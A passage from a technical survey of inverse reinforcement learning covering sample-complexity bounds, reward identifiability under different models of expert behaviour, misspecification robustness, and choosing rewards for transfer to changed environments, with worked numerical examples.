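C = log( e/(S − 1) + 8eH² (log(SAH/δ) + 4e) / ((S − 1)ε²) ).

Up to logarithmic factors, this is H³SA/ε² times (log(1/δ) + S), which matches the lower bound. The following example applies both bounds to a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 12 stages, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

| Bound | Constant times H³SA/ε² | Value of the bracket | Samples |
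|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6,750 | 4.3 | about 29,000 |
| Upper | 55,296,000 | 132.6 | about 7.33 billion |

The upper bound is about 250,000 times the lower bound. The constants contribute a factor of 8,192 and the bracketed terms a factor of 31.

Even the lower figure is not fully justified. The proof of the S term assumes at least 16 states and a horizon of at least 131, and its algebra supports only a constant hundreds of times smaller than the theorem's. For our small problem, we can rely only on the hidden-bias construction, in which the learner has to detect a bias of 0.05. This takes about 161 samples in each of 108 places, or about 17,400 in total.

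The upper figure amounts to 15 million samples for each of the 480 combinations of state, action and stage. To guarantee ε = 0.1 through the continuity theorem, the total error in each estimated distribution at the first stage must be below about 0.004. With 15 million samples and ten equally likely next states, the average error would be about 0.0006. About 330,000 samples would be enough to bring the average down to 0.004. The algorithm uses many more because its guarantee has to hold for every distribution throughout the run. It also samples the last stage as often as the first, although an error at the last stage affects the result far less.

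By the matching bounds, halving ε roughly quadruples the number of samples needed, and doubling the number of actions roughly doubles it. No algorithm can improve on this growth in the worst case. But the bounds don't determine whether this particular problem needs twenty thousand samples or several billion.

### Learning which actions the expert plays

Both bounds assume the expert's policy is known. If the expert always plays the same action in a given state and stage, one query for each state and stage is enough to learn the policy, or 120 queries in the small problem.

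An expert that mixes its actions is harder to learn from, because every action it plays, however rarely, must tie with the best one. If the expert plays R 1% of the time in some state, the learner needs about 460 queries there to see R at least once with probability 99%. Until the learner sees R, its estimated set contains rewards under which R is much worse than L. For example, the reward with 1 for L and −1 for R at the last stage is 1 away from the nearest reward under which the two tie.

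Metelli and colleagues therefore assume that the expert plays each of its actions with at least some known probability π_min. They prove that the learner needs at least

SH log(1/δ) / (8 log(1/(1 − π_min)))

samples, and uniform sampling matches this up to logarithms. For π_min = 0.01 the small problem needs at least about 6,900. As π_min approaches zero the bound goes to infinity, so without such an assumption the feasible set is not learnable even when the environment is fully known.

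### Finding just one reward

A learner who wants only one feasible reward needs far less data. Setting all the values V in the explicit form to zero removes the transition probabilities and leaves a reward of 0 for each action the expert plays and, say, −1 for every other action. This reward makes the expert optimal in any environment, so the learner need not know where any action leads. If the expert always plays the same action in a given state, 120 queries are enough for the small problem. In the L/R example, this reward describes an expert who simply likes L. The billions of samples are needed to find all the other rewards that could explain the expert's behaviour.

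This shortcut isn't available if the reward can depend only on the state, because the reward must then explain the expert's choices through where actions lead. Komanduru and Honorio (2021) study this case in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They construct a family of discounted problems with two actions. The expert's action leads to every state with equal probability, and the problems differ only in where the other action leads.

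The family of problems is built from as many points as possible on a high-dimensional sphere, with a minimum angle between them. Neighbouring points form the corners of flat facets, and each facet, together with the centre of the sphere, defines a cone. For each cone, the second action's transitions are chosen so that the expert is optimal for exactly the value functions inside the cone. The reward for each problem comes from the middle of its cone. Because no two cones overlap, each of these rewards makes the expert optimal only in its own problem, so a learner who picks the right reward has identified the problem. Fano's inequality then gives a lower bound of order S log S on the number of trajectories.

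When the number of states S rises from 10 to 1,000, S log S grows by a factor of 300 and S² by a factor of 10,000. But the two lower bounds are for different tasks. Metelli and colleagues point out that picking a reward from a finite list does not show how accurately a learner can recover the whole feasible set.

The known guarantee for finding a state-only reward is also expensive. It is the one that Komanduru and Honorio proved in 2019 for experts with a clear margin. If some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 gives the expert's action a margin of at least β in every state, their method succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of samples reaches

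(64/(αβ²)) [((S − 1)γ + 1)/(1 − γ)²]² log(4SA/δ),

where α is the smallest probability of reaching any given state in one step from the start. They summarise this as order S² log(SA), which treats α as a constant. If the first step follows a single distribution over S states, however, α is at most 1/S, and the growth is at least of order S³. With 10 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, β = 0.1, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 500 billion samples, more than the upper bound for the whole feasible set in our small problem. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but a single reward is evidently not cheap under every restriction.

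This result requires the margin β. Komanduru and Honorio explain that if the best available reward only makes the expert's action tie with another, even the smallest estimation error can leave no non-zero reward that explains the expert, and a guarantee would take infinitely many samples. Metelli and colleagues later found the same sensitivity to the state-only restriction in the feasible set.

### Learning from trajectories

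A generative model is a strong assumption, and the first question Metelli and colleagues left open was how to do without one. Their lower bound carries over to a learner who can only run trajectories from the start of an episode, but their accuracy requirement, which limits the largest error over all states, does not. If the environment leads to some state once in a million episodes, the learner cannot practically explore enough to find out what happens there, and the largest error stays large. They suggested averaging the reward error over the states a policy visits, and using the policy for which that average is largest, but they did not know whether the feasible set would still change continuously under this distance.

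Lazzati and colleagues found a way around this problem in *Reward Compatibility* by changing what the learner estimates. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores by running trajectories and then judges any given reward by how much return the expert loses under it. A state that the agent almost never reaches hardly affects that loss. The number of samples is of order

(H³SA/ε²)(S + log(1/δ)),

ignoring logarithms, which is the order that Metelli and colleagues found for the feasible set with a generative model. The rate is the same whether the expert is optimal or falls short by a known amount. It isn't a guarantee in the Hausdorff distance, though, so it solves the practical problem of learning from trajectories without settling whether the set itself is continuous.

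Metelli and colleagues also asked whether easy problems need less data than the worst case. Lindner and colleagues had already proved a bound for AceIRL that improves when there is a large gap in value between the expert's actions and the alternatives. But that bound depends on which reward the algorithm selects, and the feasible set contains rewards with large gaps, small gaps and no gaps. A measure of difficulty for the whole set would have to depend only on the environment and the expert's policy.

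## How the expert is assumed to choose

Two analysts with unlimited observations of the same expert can still infer different rewards if they assume different models of how reward produces behaviour. For example, if an expert plays L in 73% of a very long record and both analysts accept this figure, only their behaviour models can explain a disagreement about the reward.

Let g be the gap, the total for L minus the total for R. An exactly optimal expert mixes two actions only if they tie, so g = 0. Under entropy-regularised choice with λ = 0.4, g is 0.4 × log(0.73/0.27), or about 0.4. If the analyst doesn't know λ, the same formula gives g ≈ λ, which could be any positive number, so the analyst can tell from the frequency that L is better but not by how much.

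A more cautious analyst might assume only that the expert's average return is within ε of the best possible. If L is better, the expert loses g whenever it plays R, which costs it 0.27g on average. If R is better, g is negative and the average loss is −0.73g. Neither loss may exceed ε, so

−ε/0.73 ≤ g ≤ ε/0.27.

For ε = 0.2, the gap lies between −0.27 and 0.74, so the analyst can't tell which action is better. For ε = 0, the gap must be zero, as under exact optimality. The assumption is weak but can still be false. If the true gap is 0.4, the expert loses 0.108 on average, so an analyst who sets ε at 0.1 excludes the true gap.

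| Behaviour model | Gap implied by 73% L | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | 0 | Neither |
| Noisy choice, λ = 0.4 | 0.4 | L |
| Noisy choice, λ unknown | Any positive number | L |
| Average loss of at most 0.2 | −0.27 to 0.74 | Unknown |

Every row fits the record perfectly, so a longer record of the same choices would not help us choose between them.

### What each model identifies

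Skalse and Abate work out what an analyst with unlimited data can learn under three common models: exact optimality, Boltzmann rationality and entropy-regularised choice, which they call maximal causal entropy. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, which adds an ambiguity they call S'-redistribution. Suppose R leads to sL or sR with equal probability. A reward of 1 for arriving in sL and −1 for arriving in sR then averages to zero, so it changes no action's value.

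Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised policies both determine the reward up to redistribution and potential shaping. Cao and colleagues proved the entropy-regularised case for rewards that do not depend on the next state. Neither redistribution nor potential shaping affects how the reward ranks policies in that environment, so the analyst learns the whole ranking. An exactly optimal expert reveals less. If it plays every optimal action, the analyst learns which policies are optimal but in general not how the others rank. If it breaks ties by always playing the same action, the analyst may not even learn which policies are optimal.

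The two noisy models leave the same ambiguity, but they can lead to opposite conclusions. A Boltzmann-rational expert compares the best totals it could get, while an entropy-regularised expert also values having several options later. Suppose L's total is higher by 0.4, but sL offers one action and sR offers ten equally good ones. With λ = 0.4, those ten options add 0.4 × log 10, or about 0.92, to the value of R for the entropy-regularised expert, so it plays L only 21% of the time. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude that R's total is higher by 0.52.

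Skalse and Abate give a reason to take the second model seriously. Someone who expects to make mistakes has reason to prefer plans that still work when mistakes happen. For example, a traveller may choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing one connection would add more time than the faster route saves.

### Which mistakes about the expert are harmless

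To define robustness, Skalse and Abate distinguish the model f that the analyst assumes from the rule g that the expert really follows. The true reward r* produces the behaviour g(r*), and the analyst returns some reward r̂ that would explain this behaviour under f, so f(r̂) = g(r*). The model f is robust to g if:

- r̂ and r* are equivalent whenever f(r̂) = g(r*);
- f can produce every policy that g can produce;
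- two rewards that give the same policy under f are always equivalent, so the analyst would succeed if f were correct;
- f and g are different.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

Assuming exact optimality is not robust, in either sense, if the expert follows any other rule. The set of optimal actions contains just enough information to determine the optimal policies, so an analyst who gets that set wrong also gets the optimal policies wrong. Under the two noisy models, the analyst can have the wrong λ and still recover the full ranking, because the error only rescales the reward. The true λ may depend on the reward, as long as it is the same in every state. With any other error, the analyst is no longer guaranteed to recover the full ranking.

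An analyst who needs only the optimal policies can tolerate much more error in the assumed model of the expert. Boltzmann rationality is then robust to any expert that plays every action sometimes and the best actions most often. For example, suppose the totals for L, M and R are 0.5, 0.4 and −2. The expert plays L 90% of the time and otherwise slips at random, playing M and R 5% of the time each. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality with λ = 0.4 correctly identifies L as the best action, but infers that M and R are each 1.16 worse. If L became unavailable, the inferred reward would rank M and R equally, even though R's true total is 2.4 lower than M's.

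### How small errors become large ones

Two rewards are either equivalent or not, so Skalse and Abate also measure how far apart they are. They first remove shaping, redistribution and differences in scale, then take half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if one reward is the negative of the other. It is small exactly when pursuing one reward instead of the other can lose only a small fraction of the range of possible returns.

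On this scale, no continuous behaviour model can guarantee a small error in the reward, however small the error in the observed policy. The proof uses rewards close to zero. With λ = 0.4, the expert plays L 50.25% of the time if the gap is 0.004 and 49.75% if it is −0.004, so opposite preferences produce policies only half a percentage point apart. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such faint preferences may be unlikely in practice. When the expert plays L 73% of the time, an error of one percentage point moves the inferred gap by only about 0.02.

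Their results on the discount factor and the transitions do not depend on faint preferences. Let u be the immediate advantage of L over R and w the advantage of sL over sR. The true values are −1.1 and 1.5, which give a gap of 0.4. If the analyst believes that the expert gives the second stage a weight of 0.99 instead of 1, any reward with

u + 0.99w = 0.4

seems to explain the behaviour. One solution is u = 990.4 and w = −1,000. With the correct weight, this reward makes R better than L by 9.6. A small mistake about the transitions has the same effect: if the analyst believes that R leads to sL 1% of the time, when it never does, the equation is identical.

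Skalse and Abate prove a general version. Suppose that potential shaping leaves a model's policies unchanged and that actions affect the next state. Then any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 on their scale, where 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two standardised rewards. The same is true of errors in the transitions if redistribution leaves the model's policies unchanged. Both results apply to all three standard models.

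Skalse and Abate argue that a sensible selection rule, meant to exclude artificial-looking rewards such as 990 and −1,000, can't make much difference by itself, because it will choose badly for some true rewards. The problem isn't limited to unusual true rewards, since every true reward has a very different rival that fits the same behaviour.

Restricting both the true reward and the returned one helps in this example. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, w lies between −2 and 2. The gap at the correct weight is 0.4 + 0.01w, so it lies between 0.38 and 0.42. The limit prevents the error from reversing the preference here because the gap is large compared with 0.01w. If the observed gap were 0.01, the same error could still reverse the preference. The theorems therefore show that an accurate model of the environment is not enough without some limit on the reward, but they do not imply that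 every slightly wrong model gives a useless answer. Skalse and Abate also report 2021 experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong behaviour models caused large errors in the reward, but better models reduced them.

### Learning the model along with the reward

If every fixed behaviour model may be wrong, the analyst could try to learn the model and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann studied this approach in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Skalse and Abate summarise the paper's theorems as showing that a learner that looks for the simplest joint explanation of a single stream of behaviour will always face degenerate solutions, which fit the data but do not reveal the objective.

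The expert in the example could play L 73% of the time for at least three reasons. It may prefer L by 0.4 and try, with some noise, to get a high reward. It may prefer R by 0.4 and try, with the same noise, to get a low reward. Or it may play L 73% of the time out of habit, whatever its reward. If a planner is any rule that turns a reward into behaviour, each explanation pairs a planner with a reward, and we observe only the behaviour they produce together.

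A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second explanation, which sounds perverse, or the third, which seems to leave out whatever produced the habit. The complexity of an explanation can be measured by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. By this measure, the second explanation is barely more complex than the first, because it adds only two minus signs. The third needs only the policy and a statement that the reward is zero. A program that writes out the true planner and reward can be made to produce the policy by adding at most a few lines that run the planner on the reward. The third explanation can therefore never be much more complex than the truth, and it may be simpler if the expert's reasoning is full of special cases.

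Observing the expert in more environments does not change this argument, since the policy can specify what the expert does in each of them. Favouring simplicity does not identify the goal either. The shortest program for a person's behaviour may compute goals and pursue them, but the behaviour does not show which part of the program is the goal.

Another reply is that a modest assumption about what counts as a mistake is enough. This assumption is normative because it concerns what is good for the expert, not only what the expert does. We might assume, for instance, that the expert plays the best action more often than any other. This excludes the second explanation, as well as habit as a complete account of the choice. By Skalse and Abate's result for Boltzmann rationality, the analyst can then recover the optimal policies without knowing anything else about the planner, provided the expert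 also plays every action sometimes.

So the reply works for someone who wants to know what the expert should do in the same environment. It does not show how strong any preference is, and the assumption can fail, as it does for the entropy-regularised expert who values options and plays the better action only 21% of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann are still right that no record of behaviour could have supplied the assumption.

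### Experts who are known to fall short

An analyst who has information about the expert's skill can use it without specifying the pattern of the expert's mistakes. CATY-IRL does this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, by Poiani and colleagues, does too, but it also requires an optimal expert.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (May 2026), Kim and colleagues do without the optimal expert. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared limit ε_k on how far its return falls short of the best. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within its limit:

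max_d (r · d) − r · d_k ≤ ε_k for every k.

Here d_k lists how often demonstrator k visits each state and action, with later visits discounted, and the maximum is taken over the visit frequencies of all possible policies. With one choice between two actions, each demonstrator gives an interval, like the one for the expert who plays L 73% of the time, and the analyst keeps the overlap. If a second expert plays L 95% of the time and loses at most 0.02, its interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.4, which lies inside the first expert's interval for ε = 0.2.

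New demonstrators can only shrink the set. Kim and colleagues prove that a new one definitely shrinks it if

ε' < α/N,

where ε' is its declared limit, N is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of discounted time that the new one spends outside those pairs. To see why, spread the reward evenly over the N old pairs, so that each gives 1/N. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, but the newcomer loses α/N. If that exceeds its limit, the reward drops out. For 20 old pairs and a newcomer that spends half its time elsewhere, the limit must be below 0.025, on a scale where all rewards sum to 1.

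Kim and colleagues also bound how much an optimal policy can lose under any reward that remains in the set. If some mixture of the demonstrators has visit frequencies that differ from the optimal policy's by 0.1 in total, and the demonstrators' limits average 0.05, the optimal policy loses at most 0.15 under any of these rewards.

A second theorem applies even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. It requires that, for every reward under which the optimal policy would lose more than δ, at least one demonstrator is so close to its limit that this reward would push it over. The optimal policy then loses at most δ under every reward that remains. The condition is demanding because, if all the demonstrators make the same mistake, a reward that makes the mistake optimal satisfies every limit, and adding more demonstrators who make that mistake will not exclude it.

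Kim and colleagues compare this method with maximum-entropy estimation and with learning from rankings of the demonstrators. They construct datasets for which their own bound is arbitrarily small, while the optimal policy under the reward from either rival method still loses at least a fixed amount. These are worst cases, and they assume that the declared limits are true. A supervisor might know from test results how good a trainee is, but could not work out the trainee's shortfall from behaviour alone, because it depends on the unknown reward.

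### Preferences that change with time

The standard models also assume exponential discounting, with a constant discount factor γ. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study agents that discount in other ways, especially hyperbolically. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps ahead a weight of 1/(1 + kt), and behavioural researchers have found that it fits people better than exponential discounting does.

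Their example is a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has −16, and enjoying the benefits at the step after that has 30. Going home at any point gives 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is more than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, continuing is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals.

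It is therefore no longer clear what an optimal agent would do, and the same reward produces three different behaviours depending on how the agent plans. A resolute agent keeps to its first plan, so it buys and exercises. A naïve agent replans at every step but does not expect to change its mind, so it buys and goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will change its mind, so it never buys.

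An analyst who assumes exact optimality and exponential discounting would infer the wrong reward for the naïve agent. If going home is worth 0, buying a membership and then going home is optimal only if buying is worth at least 0. The analyst would conclude that the agent does not mind buying an unused membership, although the true reward for buying is −1.

Skalse and Abate prove that noisy versions of the naïve and sophisticated models determine the reward up to changes that subtract a function of the state from the corresponding Q-values. These changes are potential shaping adapted to the new discounting, but they have no simple formula and have to be computed backwards from the end of the episode. The resolute case is open, because a resolute agent's choice in a state can depend on when it arrives there.

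Even when we know how a person discounts, their behaviour may not determine which policies are optimal under a different discounting rule. Suppose we want to use the reward of a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 to plan with γ = 0.9, perhaps because we regard the person's impatience as a weakness. The person gives the next step 0.5 times the weight of the present one, whereas our planner gives it 0.9 times. Skalse and Abate show that when these weights differ, in almost every environment where episodes must end, each true reward has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under γ = 0.9. This holds for all three types of agent, even with unlimited data.

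### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

The expert may choose R 27% of the time because it prefers that mixture, rather than by mistake or because L and R are tied. For example, an inspector responsible for two sites, L and R, may want to visit L about three times as often as R. If p is the probability of choosing L, the inspector's objective could be −(p − 0.73)², which is highest at p = 0.73. No reward for individual actions makes this mixture the only optimum, because the return is then linear in p. Under such a reward, the optimal policy is either always choosing L or always choosing R, or else every mixture is optimal.

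Çelikok and colleagues study a broad class of such objectives, the concave functions of how often the agent visits each state and action. The class includes aversion to risk and penalties for departing from an easy habit, as in their example of the overburdened captain. To test a candidate reward R(s, a, d), which depends on the visit frequencies d, we fix d at the expert's frequencies d^E, which gives an ordinary reward, and check that

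max_d [d · R(d^E)] − d^E · R(d^E) = 0.

The expert must be unable to improve its return under this fixed reward. The inspector meets this condition because the slope of the objective at 73% is zero, so L and R tie. The fixed reward alone looks just like the one we would infer from exact optimality. The inspector differs in how its reward changes when the frequencies change, which a single policy does not reveal. Çelikok and colleagues therefore have to assume in advance that a limited set of parameters describes the reward.

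### Testing the behaviour model

Research on how people choose counts against the three standard models. As Skalse and Abate note, people are often sensitive to risk and inconsistent over time, and none of the models includes either trait. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them, but met serious practical obstacles. General findings about people also cannot determine a particular driver's λ or a particular mouse's discounting rule.

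An experimenter who can change the environment can test the models directly. Suppose we add a bonus of 0.2 to L, in the same units as the expert's reward. The explanations that all fitted the 73% now make different predictions.

| Explanation of 73% L | Prediction with the bonus |
|---|---|
| Exactly optimal, gap 0 | 100% |
| Noisy, seeks high reward, gap 0.4 | 82% |
| Noisy, seeks low reward, gap −0.4 | 62% |
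| Habit | 73% |

If the expert responds by playing L 82% of the time, the log-odds of L have risen by about 0.5. Under noisy choice they rise by 0.2/λ, so λ is 0.4, and we no longer have to assume it. A second bonus would test whether the noise follows the exponential formula. If it does, the expert should play L close to 88% of the time when 0.4 is added to L. To test the discounting rule, we could ask people a week in advance to commit to exercising, then ask them again on the day. Exponential discounters give the same answer both times unless their circumstances have changed.

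Historical records rarely contain such changes, so someone with only a log of past journeys may have to report a separate set of rewards for each plausible model. Even the bonus experiment rules out an expert who seeks low rewards only under the normative assumption that the bonus is good for the expert. If the bonus were bad for it, an expert who sought low rewards would also play L more often.

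## What the recovered reward is for

The choice of solution concept depends on how the recovered reward will be used as well as on the behaviour model, because ambiguity in the reward matters only if it changes the result of that use. An engineer who wants a robot to repeat a demonstrated path can use a reward that doesn't match the demonstrator's motives, as long as the robot still takes the path. A biologist who wants to know what an animal is after needs a reward that matches the animal's motives.

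### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues turn this idea into a test. Besides the data source f, which maps each reward to behaviour, they describe a use as a second function g, which maps each reward to whatever the user wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. With unlimited data, a learner finds a reward that gives the same f as the true one, and the user gets the right result if it also gives the same g. A source is therefore sufficient for a use if

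f(r) = f(r') implies g(r) = g(r') for every pair of rewards r and r'.

Each function sorts the rewards into classes. Rewards in the same class of f produce the same data, and rewards in the same class of g serve the user equally well. The source is sufficient when every class of f lies inside a class of g, which means that any two rewards that produce the same data also serve the user equally well.

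Within one environment, this orders sources and uses by how much they reveal or require about the reward. A noisy expert's policy determines which policies are optimal, and these determine the trajectories of an optimal agent. Later steps cannot recover information lost at earlier ones, so an optimal agent's trajectories leave more about the reward undetermined than almost any other source. For the same reason, almost any source is enough for a user who only wants to produce such trajectories.

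Perfectly reliable rankings are an exception. Suppose a person always ranks a good outcome above a middling one and a middling one above a bad one. L always leads to the middling outcome, and R leads to the good or the bad one with equal probability. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, R is worth 0.5 on average, so L is better if the middling outcome is worth 0.6 and worse if it is worth 0.4. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it is not enough to choose an action, even in this environment.

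A person who makes mistakes reveals more about their reward, because how often they choose the better outcome depends on how much better it is. Under noisy choice with λ = 0.4, the person chooses the good outcome over the middling one in 73% of comparisons if the middling one is worth 0.6, and in 82% if it is worth 0.4. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

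They also prove that two data sources that leave different aspects of the reward undetermined are more informative together than either is alone. This is why observing behaviour in a second environment can narrow down the reward even when more data from the first cannot.

### Imitation in the same environment

One reward is enough for imitation, since an imitator needs only an optimal policy.

However, some feasible rewards are safer to use than others. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the error of using r̂ when the true reward is r. For planning, the error is the most an agent could lose under r by following a policy that is optimal for r̂. In the example with actions L and R, the zero reward is feasible, and an agent trained on it may play R. If the true reward were the widest-margin one, the agent would lose 4. An agent trained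 on a reward of 1 for L and 0 for everything else plays L, which is optimal under every feasible reward, so the error is zero whichever of them is true. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a bad choice from the feasible set can lose the entire achievable return even when the best choice loses nothing.

Skalse and colleagues note that real training algorithms may stop short of an optimal policy, so it may be prudent to recover how the reward ranks all policies, not only which are best. A reward given only for L doesn't distinguish a near miss from a disaster, which matters if the agent is only partly trained.

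Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the number of demonstrations that imitation takes. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. With

(32/ε²) log(2d/δ)

sufficiently long trajectories, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward loses at most ε per step, on average, under the expert's reward, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 19,000 trajectories. Like Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, this one covers only performance in the expert's own environment, not the weights.

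### Training in a changed environment

Now suppose the two actions swap outcomes, so that L leads to sR and R leads to sL. Under the true reward, L totals −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 and R totals 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, so R is better by 2.6. Before the swap, every reward in this table made L optimal.

| Reward | L minus R, original | L minus R, swapped | Choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.4 | −2.6 | R |
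| Halved | 0.2 | −1.3 | R |
| Unchosen option changed | 2.5 | −1.5 | R |
| Widest margin | 4 | 0 | Either |
| Constant (zero) | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Shaped | 0.4 | 0.4 | L |
| Pays only for L | 1 | 1 | L |

As before, let u be the immediate advantage of L over R and w the advantage of sL over sR. The original choice depends on u + w, but the choice after the swap depends on u − w. When the expert chooses L, we learn only that u + w is not negative. Exchanging u and w leaves that sum unchanged and reverses the sign of u − w, so for every feasible reward that favours R after the swap, another favours L by the same amount. Under exact optimality, we therefore can't infer from the expert's behaviour which action is better after the swap. With a noisy expert and a known λ, we would also know that u + w is exactly 0.4, but this barely helps. With rewards between −1 and 1, u − w could still be anything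 from −3.6 to 3.6.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say that IRL generalises to a range of environments if, in each one, all the rewards it might return produce the same optimal behaviour. Their experts maximise reward plus a term, such as an entropy bonus, that makes the best policy unique and keeps every action in use. For these experts, IRL generalises to all transition probabilities near the original ones, and to all safety limits, if and only if the possible rewards differ from the expert's by at most a constant. This holds however small the neighbourhood around the original probabilities is, because it always contains two sets of transition probabilities that together rule out every other difference.

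When there are at least two states, potential shaping can change the reward by more than a constant without changing the observed behaviour. IRL with unrestricted rewards therefore never meets the condition, and the user has to collect more evidence or restrict the rewards.

One way to restrict the candidate rewards is to allow only weighted sums of known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that behaviour then determines the reward exactly if no non-zero combination of the features is a shaping term, or a mixture of a shaping term and the costs that define the safety limits. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can check this with a rank calculation before observing the expert.

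In the L/R example, the two earlier features, one for taking R and one for being in sL, fail the check. A single feature for being in sL passes, and a gap of 0.4 fixes its weight at 0.4. But the theorem also assumes that the expert's reward is among those allowed, which is false here. After the swap, the recovered reward correctly favours R, but by 0.4 instead of the true 2.6.

The theorem requires correct behaviour in every nearby environment, so a user interested in only one environment may need less. For example, three of the rewards in the table lead the agent to choose R after the swap, although only one is the true reward.

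A learner who overlooks a safety limit can infer the wrong reward. In an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, an expert chooses between two actions with rewards 0 and 2, with λ = 1, but may take the better one at most 75% of the time, and does so exactly that often. A learner who overlooks the limit infers a reward gap of log 3, or about 1.1, and predicts that the expert would still take the better action 75% of the time without the limit, when the true figure is 88%. A learner who knows about the limit can infer only that the gap is at least 1.1.

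Skalse and colleagues prove an even more pessimistic result for rewards that may depend on the next state. L never led to sR before the swap, so the data don't constrain the reward for reaching sR through L. After the swap, L always leads there, so the learned reward for taking L could have any value. They prove that the same freedom exists wherever the transition probabilities change, however slightly. As with the theorems on small errors in the transitions, how much this matters depends on whether rewards are bounded. If L leads to sR only 1% of the time in the new environment and rewards lie between −1 and 1, this freedom can change the expected reward of L by at most 0.02. The freedom disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

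### Choosing a reward for one use

A user who cannot collect more evidence still has to act. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the reward r̂ that minimises the largest error

max over feasible r of d(r̂; r),

where d(r̂; r) is the error, for the use in question, of relying on r̂ when r is true. Geometrically, r̂ is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the feasible set. A set's centre need not belong to the set, just as the centre of a ring is not on the ring.

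Their example is a driver who is late and drives at 100 km/h where the limit is 50. Suppose only two rewards could explain this. Either the driver always likes to go fast, or the driver breaks the limit only when late. For a day with time to spare, the two rewards predict speeds of 100 and 50 km/h, so relying on either risks an error of 50. A reward that predicts 75 can be wrong by at most 25. We know this reward is not the driver's, but it gives the smallest worst-case error.

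How much such a choice helps depends on how error is measured for the intended use. If the error is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as a distance does, the best choice can at most halve the worst error of an arbitrary feasible reward. If the error is the straight-line distance between rewards, the best choice reduces that worst error to 71% or less of its value. The planning error is not symmetric, which is why it could fall from 4 to 0 in the imitation example. Someone with two uses may need two different rewards, because the best choice for one can do badly at the other.

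Suppose we want to predict how much better R is than L in the swapped environment. The feasible set allows anything from −4 to 4, so the safest prediction is 0, which could be wrong by as much as 4. If we also observe an exactly optimal expert playing R in the environment where both actions lead to sL, the range narrows to between 0 and 4. The safest prediction is then 2, which can be wrong by at most 2, and the true value is 2.6. A user who needs only an action can now choose R without risk of loss.

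Lazzati and Metelli simulated a similar task, in which an agent travels along a three-lane road with some randomness. Its true reward is 0.7 for each ball it meets, 0.1 for each square and 0.2 for each triangle. The aim is to estimate how much better always steering left is than always steering right, and the true difference is 0.39. They used one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three comparisons between trajectories, all consistent with the true reward.

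Across the feasible rewards, the difference between the policies ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the evidence did not establish which policy is better. The chosen reward gave a difference of 0.2, which is off by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary feasible reward could be off by as much as 1.64. The problem is small and its dynamics are known exactly. It mainly shows that users can see from the width of the range, before acting, how little the evidence supports.

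### Averaging over the feasible set

Planning for the worst case can be too cautious and hard to compute. The later *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* minimises the average loss over the feasible rewards instead. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss is the optimal policy for the average reward, or centroid.

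Averaging the rewards requires choosing how to weight them. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies optimal for a larger share of the rewards than others. Lazzati and Metelli remove this imbalance by limiting the values V and the penalties A instead of the rewards. Every set of values then appears alongside its negative, so the shaping terms average to zero, and the average penalty is the same for every action the expert does not play. After a change of units, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 to any other action there. For an entropy-regularised expert, the centroid is log π(a | s).

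The centroid reward can be recovered from very little data. If a deterministic expert visits 20 states, each of which appears in at least a tenth of sufficiently long trajectories, then 60 such trajectories are enough to find the centroid exactly with probability 95%. In the original environment, any policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal under the expert's reward.

After the swap, the algorithm gives the wrong answer in our example. In states the expert never visited, it assigns each action a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions. With two actions in each second-stage state, L totals 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and R totals 0 + 1 = 1, so the agent plays L and loses 2.6. The evidence does not support this preference for L. If we give equal weight to all feasible rewards whose four numbers lie between −1 and 1, L and R tie after the swap, because each such reward has a mirror image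 with the opposite preference. The centroid favours L only because of how it weights the rewards.

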